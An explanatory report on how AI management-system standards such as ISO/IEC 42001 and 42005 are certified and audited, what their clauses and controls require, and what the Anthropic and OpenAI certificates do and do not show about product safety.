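# How AI management-system standards are used to assure the safety of AI products

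## What a management-system standard is, and what it means to certify one

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations govern the artificial intelligence (AI) they develop, sell or use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary standards for industries worldwide, published it in December 2023. ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system. An organisation of any size can adopt the standard and hire an outside firm to audit its compliance. If the organisation passes, the firm issues a certificate. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates.

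ISO/IEC (2023) defines a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs processes to achieve them. An AI management system (AIMS) is the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI, not a piece of software. In a small company, it might consist of a written policy, a list of risks with a person responsible for each, a rule about who approves a launch, a log of complaints and a yearly review.

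People outside a company often treat its certificates as evidence about what it sells. Buyers use certificates for ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, to choose suppliers and to decide who may bid for contracts, according to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was then the world association of the bodies that oversee certifiers.) Buyers and regulators can use an AI certificate the same way. How strong that evidence is depends on what the auditors examined.

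### Product standards and management-system standards

A product standard for bicycle helmets would typically specify a test in which a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto an anvil from a set height and measures the shock that reaches the head. The helmet passes if the shock stays under the limit. The laboratory does not need to know anything about the firm that made the helmet, so a badly run workshop could pass by sending in a good one.

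Under a management-system standard, an auditor visiting a helmet manufacturer would check how the firm identifies the ways a helmet can fail, who decides what to do about a faulty batch of foam, whether complaints about buckles reach the designers, and whether senior managers periodically review any of this. The auditor can complete the audit without testing any helmets.

A crash test provides strong evidence about the helmets tested, but much weaker evidence about those the factory makes later. An audit of the firm also provides evidence about later helmets, but only indirectly, because it relies on the assumption that a well-run firm makes sound products.

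IAF and ISO write that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". Customers can expect a certified firm to consistently deliver what they and the law require. They should not conclude that every item will conform, that the product is better than a competitor's, or that anyone has certified the product itself. In *Joint IAF ISO Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, the two bodies similarly warn that a certified food company may still have to recall its products.

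The separation is not complete, because IAF and ISO also expect a certified firm to specify its product's characteristics, monitor them, and correct faults found after delivery. A quality auditor therefore does consider the product, though mostly through the firm's own specifications and measurements. What the audit shows about the product then depends largely on how demanding those specifications are. Regulators and customers set many of the specifications for a helmet maker.

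### Plan, do, check, act

Management-system standards share a working method, the plan-do-check-act cycle. The helmet maker *plans* when it lists what could go wrong, such as a buckle that opens on impact, and chooses a remedy and a target. It *does* when it puts the new buckle into production and trains the staff who fit it. It *checks* when it counts returned helmets, audits its own procedures and reports the results to management. It *acts* when it looks for the cause of whatever went wrong and changes the design or the procedure. The next round of planning starts from the changed design or procedure.

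This repetition is particularly useful for AI because a one-off approval can go out of date. ISO/IEC note that some AI systems keep learning during use, which changes their behaviour. Even a model that does not learn during use may get a new version, new instructions or a new group of users within months.

The standards also share a structure. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the main AI governance instruments, places ISO/IEC 42001 in the same architecture as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. All three put their requirements in clauses 4 to 10, under the same headings: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Much of the wording is identical too. A company that already runs an information-security management system can extend it to AI instead of building a separate one, and its staff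 will recognise most of the vocabulary.

ISO uses the same structure for management-system standards on cocoa farming, adventure tourism and the prevention of bribery, so the structure has to be general. Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary for privacy professionals, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "light on detail" and notes that organisations must monitor and measure performance but may decide what to monitor and measure. ISO intends this generality, presenting the standard as a way of managing AI risks across a whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The same requirements can therefore cover a bank's credit model and a chatbot for lonely people, but they do not list the failures peculiar to either.

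### Who checks whom

This kind of checking is generally called *conformity assessment*, which means any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) applies the term to products, services, people and organisations, and sorts the activities by who carries them out.

A company may check itself and announce that it conforms, which is called self-declaration or first-party assessment. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does it on the company's behalf and under its control.

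A customer may do the checking instead. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot for its patients could send its own staff or a hired firm to examine the developer. ISO/IEC call this second-party assessment, because the assessor has a user's interest in the outcome. They also count assessments by regulators and consumer organisations as second-party, because these bodies represent users.

Certification requires a third party, an assessor that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. The certificate is a written statement that the assessor has found that the requirements are met. According to ISO/IEC, this statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

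ISO writes the standards but, according to its advice on certification, does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them. "ISO-certified" is therefore a loose term, because the certificate comes from a *certification body*, an independent firm that audits the organisation. The organisation chooses that firm, and ISO recommends comparing several. This gives the certifier a reason to please its clients, since it depends on them for income.

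*Accreditation* is the main answer to that worry. An accreditation body, usually a national one, examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. The American accreditation body ANAB, for example, assesses certifiers at their offices and watches their auditors at work. In both settings, according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, its assessors check whether the certifier stays focused on the results that certification should produce. The organisation therefore runs its management system, the certification body audits the organisation, and the accreditation body checks the certification body.

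Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all kinds of management systems. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems because, according to ISO (2025), the auditors "themselves need specialised knowledge" of matters such as data quality and transparency. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), coordinates the national accreditation bodies. It took over the work of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories in 2026. When ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, Global ACI (2026) issued a transition timetable the same day. Accreditation bodies have until 31 March 2027 to prepare, and from 31 March 2028 accredited certification bodies may issue new certificates only to the new edition.

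The chain has a gap because certification bodies can operate without accreditation. ISO cautions against assuming that an unaccredited body is disreputable, but Davies advises companies to choose an accredited one. Anyone can check whether a company's certificate is accredited by searching IAF CertSearch, a public database, or asking the certifier.

The certification body audits the company's processes, and the accreditation body checks how the certification body works, which is a step further from the product. Accreditation makes it more likely that the audit was competent and fair, but even a well-conducted audit of processes does not test the product.

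### Audits and tests

Testing and auditing are different activities in conformity assessment, although everyday speech treats the words as near-synonyms. ISO/IEC defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of a blood test, in which a laboratory takes a sample and measures what is in it. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and judges objectively how far the object fulfils requirements known in advance.

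A test of a chatbot might run 500 scripted conversations in which a simulated user mentions wanting to die, and count how often the chatbot offers a crisis line. An auditor of the developer's management system would instead use documents, records and interviews to find out whether the developer had identified suicidal users as a risk, whether it had run the tests it planned, who read the results, and what changed afterwards.

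The quality of a developer's process can differ from the quality of its product. Suppose the developer decides that an 80% success rate is acceptable, writes down its reasons, runs the test on schedule and scores 82%. An auditor may find the process in good order even though the chatbot fails 90 of those 500 users. A rival's chatbot might score 99% because one gifted engineer took an interest in it, but the company would do badly in an audit if it had no written procedure. Its score could also fall when the engineer leaves, which is the kind of problem management systems are meant to prevent.

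An auditor can look at test results, and a good one will. ISO/IEC list products among the things that people can audit. But an auditor who certifies a management system normally reads the results of tests that the company designed and ran. Auditors also check only a sample of the records, so a clean audit doesn't show what the other records contain.

### The family of AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001 and its several companion documents differ in whether they contain requirements or only advice, though companies sometimes cite them together as if they were interchangeable. In ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, a Type A management-system standard (MSS) contains requirements, while a Type B standard offers recommendations or supporting information. A certifier needs requirements to audit against, so no one can hold a certificate for a document that only gives guidance.

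| Standard | Content | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system on people and society | The same organisations |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for those who audit and certify AI management systems | Certification and accreditation bodies |
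| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
| EN 18286 | Requirements for a quality management system, in support of the EU's AI Act | Providers of AI systems that fall under the Act |

None of the five is a product standard like the helmet test. EN 18286 comes closest, because it is meant to help providers meet legal duties that apply to particular AI systems. Certification bodies could in principle certify AI products under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO notes that such a scheme could use ISO/IEC 42006.

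### Two risks that are hard to measure

This arrangement works less well for conversational AI, because some of the harm it can do has no obvious equivalent of the anvil. Two areas of risk matter most here.

*User psychological safety* means protecting users from mental harm by a product, such as a worsened crisis, a reinforced delusion or emotional dependence. For example, suppose someone who has slept badly for a week tells a chatbot that the neighbours are sending coded messages through their car headlights. Helping to decode the messages would do harm, so a safer chatbot would gently doubt the idea and suggest talking to a friend or a doctor. In writing on management, "psychological safety" usually means that employees can admit mistakes or raise concerns without fear of punishment. The two senses are easy to confuse because a management-system audit may well touch on whether staff feel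 free to report problems.

*Boundary protection* means keeping a chatbot within set limits towards its user, so that it doesn't make sexual advances, pose as human, or pressure the user to stay. Commonly, a user types that it is late and time for bed, and a chatbot that keeps to its limits says good night. If it replies that it will be lonely and asks for five more minutes, it is pressuring the user to stay, even if no single sentence in the exchange looks alarming.

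Both kinds of harm fall within the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an AI system impact assessment. ISO/IEC define this as a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. The standard sets no threshold that a product must meet for either harm. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, and, as Dhiman notes, the decision about what counts as an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or, in the EU, law. ISO/IEC also acknowledge, in a note to their definition of a control (a measure that maintains or changes a risk), that controls do not always have the intended effect. A company can therefore identify the risk of emotional dependence, adopt a measure against it, record everything properly and still sell a chatbot that begs users not to leave. Evidence is needed to establish how often that happens and whether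 certification makes it less likely.

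## ISO/IEC 42001: what the standard requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) sets out the requirements for an AI management system in clauses 4 to 10, which fill only about twelve pages. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. Four annexes fill most of the rest, and the longest by far gives guidance on controls. ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an auditor works mainly from the sentences with "shall".

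The clauses are easier to follow when applied to an example, here an invented company with 40 employees. The company sells secondary schools a program that marks pupils' essays and writes comments on them. The program runs on a language model that the company rents from a larger AI developer.

### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Clause 4 requires the company to determine the external and internal issues that affect its management system, such as laws, competitors, contracts and its own policies. It must also consider the purpose of its AI systems and determine its role for each one. The essay company is a provider to the schools and a customer of the AI developer, and these roles influence which requirements and controls apply to it. Each organisation decides which issues are relevant, except that all must determine whether climate change is one of them.

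The company then identifies its interested parties, which ISO/IEC 42001 defines as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe themselves to be affected. Pupils are therefore interested parties, even though the schools pay for the product. The company must determine what its interested parties require, but it also decides which of those requirements to address through the management system. It could note that pupils want a person to read their work and then decide not to address that requirement through the system.

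The company sets the boundaries of its management system and records them in a scope document. A company with several products may include only one. "Top management" then means the people who run that part of the business, not necessarily the chief executive.

Clause 5 requires top management to provide resources for the AI management system, build it into ordinary business processes, and make someone responsible for its conformity and for reporting on its performance. Top management must also establish a written AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, gives a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Clause 5 does not require the policy to include a commitment to safety or to the welfare of users, although a company can add one.

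### Risk assessment (clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2)

Clause 6 covers planning and contains most of what is specific to AI. The company first sets risk criteria, which must help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then defines a process for assessing risks against those criteria.

In a risk assessment, the company identifies risks, assesses how each would affect the organisation, individuals and societies if it materialised, and makes a realistic estimate of its likelihood where it can. From the consequences and likelihood, it determines a level for each risk, compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. It has to design the process so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results.

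Many companies use a scoring grid to decide which risks to treat. Suppose the essay company rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and treats every risk that scores 12 or more. One risk is that the program gives unfairly low marks to pupils who write in a second language. The company rates this 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood, for a score of 12, so it must treat the risk. Another risk is that a pupil writes about wanting to die and gets back only punctuation corrections, because no teacher has read the essay. The company rates this 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, for a score of 10, so it accepts the risk. The standard does not require a scoring grid, but it does not forbid this result either.

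The definition of risk makes such results more likely. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. A company must identify the risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. If the essay company's main objective is to halve the time teachers spend on marking, then essays that no teacher reads serve that objective. The duty to assess consequences for individuals tends to make such results less likely. A note also lets each company choose to use a definition from its own sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards that defines risk in terms of harm.

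### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability (clause 6.1.3)

Once the company knows which risks it will not accept as they stand, it chooses how to treat them and determines the controls it needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A, the standard's list of 38 reference controls, to verify that it has not left out anything necessary. People who use Annex A as a checklist reverse this order. The company also has to identify any controls it needs beyond those in Annex A and consider the implementation guidance in Annex B.

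The company records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The statement is usually a table with a row for each control and columns for the decision, the reason and the state of implementation. A firm of accountants that only uses AI tools bought from others might exclude the control on preparing training data because it trains no models. Under the standard, a company can exclude a control because the risk assessment does not show a need for it or because no outside rule requires it. Since the company wrote the risk criteria, its own tolerance for risk can justify leaving a control out. An auditor can see that decision in the statement, but the statement does not ensure that the decision was strict.

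The final output of the clause is a risk treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risks, those that remain after treatment. Their approval may be the most useful record in the system for an accident investigator, because it shows that the managers knew about a risk and accepted it.

These steps leave a company enough room to meet the standard while accepting a known risk for lack of bargaining power. In Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), the certification body Schellman describes how StackAware, a small company that obtained a certificate, handled clause 6. StackAware used OpenAI's models and knew that an earlier breach at OpenAI had exposed some customers' data to others. It wanted its own installation but decided it was too small a customer to negotiate one, so it accepted the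 risk. It passed part of its copyright risk to OpenAI through an indemnity in the contract. It also opted out of letting OpenAI train on its confidential data, to reduce the chance that the data would appear in other customers' answers. StackAware applied all of the Annex A controls and added a policy inviting ethical hackers to report flaws. Schellman sells audits and presents the case as a success, but its account is still fair evidence of how much room the steps leave.

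### The AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4)

A risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, whereas an impact assessment starts from the people the system may affect. The company must define a process for assessing how developing, providing or using its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the law that applies there.

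The essay company intends a teacher to check each mark before a pupil sees it. A foreseeable misuse is that a tired teacher approves thirty marks without reading any of the essays. The assessment should therefore describe how this would affect pupils. If the company does this honestly, it will record the essay about wanting to die as a possible harm to a child, whatever its score on the risk grid.

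The company must document the result of its AI system impact assessment and consider it in the risk assessment. The duty to "consider" the result does not require the company to change its risk scores, delay a launch or add a control. The company "can" share the result with interested parties where it sees fit, but it does not have to publish it.

The impact assessment clause does not limit the duty to systems with high potential impact, although Dhiman describes the assessment as necessary for those systems. The company designs the process and can assess low-impact systems more briefly.

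StackAware's impact assessment, as Schellman describes it, dealt largely with indirect effects on society. The company used OpenAI's speech-to-text service and noted that such technology could give the public better access to trial transcripts, and that criminals might imitate officials' voices. It considered the water used in training large models. It also weighed the jobs that AI might eliminate against its own shortage of staff and need to work quickly. The clause permits a company to weigh its own convenience against effects on people outside it.

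Clause 6 ends by requiring the company to set AI objectives that agree with its policy and are measurable where practicable, and to plan how to reach them. The company must also plan any changes it makes to the management system.

### Support, operation and improvement (clauses 7 to 10)

Clause 7, on support, requires the company to provide resources, make sure the people whose work affects its AI are competent, keep evidence of their competence, tell staff about the AI policy, and decide who communicates what to whom. The company must also control its documents so that employees use the current version of a procedure and auditors can find old records.

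Clause 8 mostly requires the company to carry out what it planned under clause 6. Clause 6 requires the company to have a process for assessing risks, and clause 8 requires it to run that process at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The same applies to risk treatment and impact assessment. The company must keep the results each time, so an auditor can compare the written procedure with dated assessments. A company that never used its procedure would not meet clause 8.

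Clause 9 requires the company to monitor and measure performance, choosing what to measure, how and when. The company must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals, using its own staff or hired outsiders. Top management must then review the system, using audit results, monitoring data and problems since the last review, and record what it decides to change.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how an ordinary business, the logistics company TVS SCS UK, approached the standard for its internal AI assistant. The company first mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing management systems, above all the one for information security, which included periodic assessments of risk by likelihood and impact. To evaluate the assistant, it planned regular feedback interviews with the groups of employees whose use of AI could benefit the company most. Such interviews are a sensible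 way to find out whether an office tool is useful, but clause 9 would also allow a company to rely on them for a product that might harm its most vulnerable users, where they would be a poor way to detect that harm.

Clause 10 requires continual improvement and corrective action. When the company finds a nonconformity, it must deal with the problem and its consequences, look for the cause, remove it if necessary, check whether the remedy worked and keep a record.

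The management system is supposed to be improved in response to failures. Suppose that in March a teacher complains about the essay on wanting to die. The company apologises, traces the fault to a setting that let teachers release marks unread, and removes the setting. It raises the likelihood score for such cases from 2 to 4, so the risk now scores 20 and needs treatment. At the next management review, senior managers ask why nobody foresaw the problem.

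However, what the company learns depends on whether the incident counts as a nonconformity, which ISO/IEC define as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. A requirement is a need or expectation that is stated, implied by custom or imposed by law. If the company had never promised that a person would read each essay, it could argue that its program worked as specified. A careful company would act anyway, and an auditor might insist that schools generally expect such a safeguard. But the standard does not treat every harmful event as a nonconformity, so a company with few written requirements about harm may record few nonconformities.

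### The Annex A controls

Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the control titles in a crosswalk that matches the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with its own AI Risk Management Framework. The crosswalk uses Annex B's numbers, which mirror those of Annex A.

| Group | Number of controls | Examples in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy; review it |
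| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Define who is responsible for what; give people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and people that a system depends on |
| A.5 Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups; assess effects on society |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Test a system against its specification; monitor it in use and log events |
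| A.7 Data | 5 | Check the quality of data; record where it came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Tell users about incidents; let outsiders report harmful effects |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Set objectives for responsible use; keep to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Agree which company is responsible for what; manage suppliers |

The largest group of controls covers a system from its first specification through design, testing and release to daily operation. For the essay company, its control on verification and validation means deciding how to test the marks before release, and its control on event logs means being able to reconstruct what the program told a particular pupil. The controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities matter a good deal to a company that rents its language model, because the AI developer can change the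 model's behaviour without changing the essay program.

The controls concern what the organisation does, and none of the 38 titles names a result that its product must achieve. One item in NIST's framework calls for a company to demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment and that the remaining risk stays within the company's tolerance. NIST's crosswalk matches this item with the standard's clause on carrying out risk assessments and its controls on testing, monitoring and event logs. Those activities can help to show that a system is safe, but a company can carry out all of them and learn that its system is unsafe. A match in the crosswalk therefore does not mean that the two texts require the same thing.

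The label "normative" on Annexes A and B causes some confusion, because it usually marks text an organisation has to follow. Annex A lists 38 controls. An organisation must compare its own controls with this list and justify any it leaves out, but it does not have to adopt them all. Annex B gives advice on implementing each control, which the organisation must consider but need not follow. Annexes C and D are "informative", so they contain no requirements. Annex C lists objectives that an organisation might set and sources of risk such as model drift, in which a system's performance worsens as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. Annex D discusses using the standard in different sectors and alongside other management systems.

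ISO/IEC 42001 also states that the Annex A controls "are not exhaustive". For example, none of the control titles mentions checking a user's age or responding to a user in crisis. A company that needs such measures to address its risks has to design them or take them from another source, then list them in its statement of applicability with the Annex A controls.

### What the standard leaves open

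ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no test, error rate or threshold for any AI system. Each organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its management accepts the remaining risk.

One argument for not setting fixed limits is that the standard has to fit very different organisations. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one tumour. A game studio that uses AI to write dialogue may worry about slurs or about a villain who frightens small children. No common error rate would make sense for both. A limit written in 2023 might also have looked lax or pointless by 2026 because the technology has changed so quickly. ISO/IEC say in the introduction that organisations need to balance governance against innovation, and that the document deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes.

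Another argument is that other rules can supply the missing numbers. Clause 4 requires a company to consider the laws that apply to it, and the company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a country set a maximum failure rate for essay-marking programs, the company would have to include that rate in its management system, without any amendment to the standard. This works well where such laws exist.

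Some evidence also suggests that organisations benefit from the standard as it is. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risks, cites studies that report improvements in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations in logistics and health care adopted the standard. These are benefits to the organisations, though, and reputation and trust can improve without a product becoming safer.

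The main objection is that two certified firms may accept very different risks. Suppose a rival to the essay company has a rule that it always treats a risk of death to a child, however unlikely, so it builds a feature that holds back any worrying essay until a teacher has read it. The essay company, with its threshold of 12, built nothing until the complaint in March. Both companies wrote down their criteria, applied them consistently and got management's approval, so both could have passed the same audit, and a school comparing their certificates would not see that they handled this risk differently.

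*CORTEX* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains neither a technical taxonomy of AI failures nor a risk measure for scoring and comparing systems. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, adds that audit findings are also hard to compare. The same finding against the same clause may, from one case to another, reflect a weakness in a different part of the system or a different degree of maturity, and so need a different repair. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and standards, and lists a lack of operational guidance for risk assessment among the four main problems that companies face. It argues that the documents explain in detail how an assessment should be structured, but give much less help with performing one.

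*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a more specific set of criteria, the AI Assessment Catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a long questionnaire for examining one AI system step by step. It has several criteria each for fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor who completed it would know much more about the essay program than an auditor of the company's management system would. But the catalogue cannot prove legal compliance on its own either, and examining every product this thoroughly would be expensive for a small company.

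Leaving companies to set their own criteria is more troubling because they lack an established way of doing it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management standards typically base such criteria on explicit methods for finding a tolerable level of risk. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they add particular safeguards. Such a threshold might be used to decide what to do once a model can help build a weapon. It is less useful for emotional dependence, because a chatbot needs no unusual ability to plead with a user to keep talking.

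The need for flexibility is a convincing reason not to set universal thresholds, but a weaker reason to let each company keep its own thresholds private. ISO/IEC could have let a hospital and a game studio choose their own criteria while requiring both to publish them. Instead, companies must make their AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and clause 6 does not require them to disclose their risk criteria or accepted risks to anyone outside the company. A buyer who wants to know what risks a certified company tolerates has to ask, and the company may refuse to answer.

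### ISO/IEC 42005 and the impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 contains only a few sentences on the impact assessment. The companion standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), covers it in 39 pages. Its main text describes how to set up an assessment process and then, at about twice the length, what to document, including the system's purpose and data, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and its possible failures. The annexes include guidance on use with ISO/IEC 42001, a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and an example template. A company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following this advice.

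The final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, recommends that an organisation consider a new assessment when the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance or the applicable law changes, and that it finish the assessment before making the change. If the essay company wanted to sell its program to primary schools, it would reassess first, because younger children would be reading the comments. It would also reassess before switching to another language model, even if teachers still saw the same screens.

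The draft also lets an organisation reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems, in which case it should document what it means by high-risk and may use a shorter assessment to sort its systems. The organisation should assign responsibility for setting the scope of the assessment, finding resources, consulting the people concerned and escalating problems. It should also consider whether those it appoints have the experience and access to information they need.

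The definitions may matter most for users' psychological safety. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use the developer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". According to a note, this includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A developer who follows this definition cannot easily dismiss a harmful use by pointing out that the terms of service forbid it. Teenagers predictably write about their troubles, sometimes in homework, so a company whose AI product handles their essays should plan for it.

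Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005 leaves the organisation to set its own thresholds. It has a clause on establishing thresholds for sensitive uses, which it defines as those that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies. Its guidance gives the organisation a better list of questions, but the organisation still decides the answers.

### Psychological and emotional harm

The risk and impact assessment requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 refer to consequences for individuals, groups and societies, but do not name psychological or emotional harm. None of the titles of the 38 controls mentions mental health, dependence or distress. A company can include such harms under the general wording of the requirements, and one that sells a product for lonely people could hardly justify leaving them out.

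The implementation guidance seems to go a little further. The consultancy Thamer James has published two summaries of what organisations should consider in an impact assessment. *ISO 42001 societal impacts of AI systems* (2025) mentions "possible psychological impacts of AI systems" in an entry on health and welfare, and *ISO 42001 impacts of AI systems* (2025) lists the well-being of users. These are a consultant's paraphrases, so they are weak evidence of ISO's wording. If they are accurate, a company has to think about psychological harm, since it must consider the guidance, but it does not have to measure or reduce that harm.

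The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 mentions harmful, unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental damage and job losses, but not psychological harm. The definitions do not single it out either. Other general taxonomies are more explicit. *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has a separate table for emotional or psychological injury. The entries include distortion of a user's sense of reality and addiction after prolonged interaction, which are close to the reinforced delusions and emotional dependence at issue with chatbots.

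This difference matters in an audit because a company that ignored a harm named in the standard has to explain the omission. If the text refers only to "individuals", the auditor relies more on the company's own list of risks and on knowing the product well enough to notice what the list omits.

### Publication, European adoption and further work

The standard's timing may partly explain this omission. According to the AI Standards Hub, an online database of AI standards, work on it began in August 2020 and reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023. Its introduction focuses on automated decisions, lack of transparency and systems that keep learning during use, which were the usual worries about AI before millions of people began talking to chatbots about their lives.

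CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. The European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, adopts the 2023 text without modification, according to the endorsement notice from CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrotechnical standards. The national standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make the standard law. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction from the Estonian standards body EVS, says that the standard does not replace laws or regulations. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is the purpose of a separate standard, EN 18286.

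In June 2026, the work programme of the responsible ISO committee listed no revision of ISO/IEC 42001. It listed ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing the standard, which ISO says will also describe the competencies people should have to work on AI management systems. DIN's *Information technology*, a project entry from the German standards body, dates the start of work on the guide to 11 March 2025. More than a year later, the guide was still listed as a newly registered project.

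Two other drafts on ISO's list are more relevant to conversational AI. One gives guidance on the risks of generative AI and had reached the committee stage. The other covers "AI-enhanced nudging" and had gone out to national standards bodies for a vote. Nudging means steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, and a chatbot that urges users to stay a little longer does something similar. Organisations seeking certification will work from the 2023 requirements until ISO revises ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

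## The Anthropic and OpenAI certificates: how certification works and what it covers

Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that its AI management system had gained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic (2025) included details that help others check the claim. It named the auditor, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredits and oversees the auditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). It also said that the certificate was on its Trust Center, a website where customers can look up the company's security documents.

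OpenAI has published less. Its customer page, *Security & privacy*, describes an AI management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models" and shows a badge with the words "ISO 42001 Certified". The page does not name the certification body or give the certification date. StackPosture, an anonymously run website that tracks companies' security credentials, listed the certificate with the date 10 June 2026, so OpenAI probably had it by then. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives the public access to the company's certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer who wants to see the AI certificate will probably have to ask for it.

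Outsiders cannot check whether an accreditation body oversees OpenAI's certifier unless they know who the certifier is, though none of this suggests that the certificate is doubtful.

### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out the steps for certification. Suppose the essay-marking company applies for a certificate. It tells the certification body which products and activities it wants to include, how many people and sites are involved, and which work it outsources. The certification body checks that it has people competent to audit the company, works out how many days they will need, and signs a contract.

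ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for AI audits, requires the certifier to ask in advance whether the client will withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive, such as source code or raw data. Under the standard, a certifier that cannot do an adequate audit without the information must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until they arrange access. The rule matters for AI laboratories because they guard their models and training data closely. However, a certificate does not have to list what the auditors did not see, so its readers depend on the certifier's judgement of what was adequate.

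In *stage 1* of the audit, the auditors check whether the company is ready. They read the scope document, the AI policy, the risk criteria, the impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and they ask managers how they understand the standard. They also look at whether internal audits and management reviews are under way. If the essay company has never held a management review, the auditors will warn it that this could count as a nonconformity in the next stage. The company can then hold one before they return.

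In *stage 2*, the auditors look for evidence that the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. They might pick three recent updates to the marking program and ask for the test results, the name of the person who approved each release and the risk assessment behind it. If the company's procedure calls for a test on essays by pupils who write in a second language, and one of the three updates was released without that test, the auditors would record a nonconformity.

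Auditors grade nonconformities by their effect on the management system. A major nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. One missed test would probably be minor, but if nobody had run the test for a year, auditors would have good reason to call it major. Several minor findings about the same requirement can also add up to a major one. The grade does not measure harm to users. A single missed test could let a serious fault reach thousands of them, while a company that went years without a management review would have a major nonconformity even if nobody was hurt.

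The company must analyse the cause of each finding and explain what it will do about it. The certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but it must verify that the company has corrected a major one. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage before certification. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. This guards against auditors who have grown too friendly with a client, although the person deciding relies mostly on what the auditors wrote.

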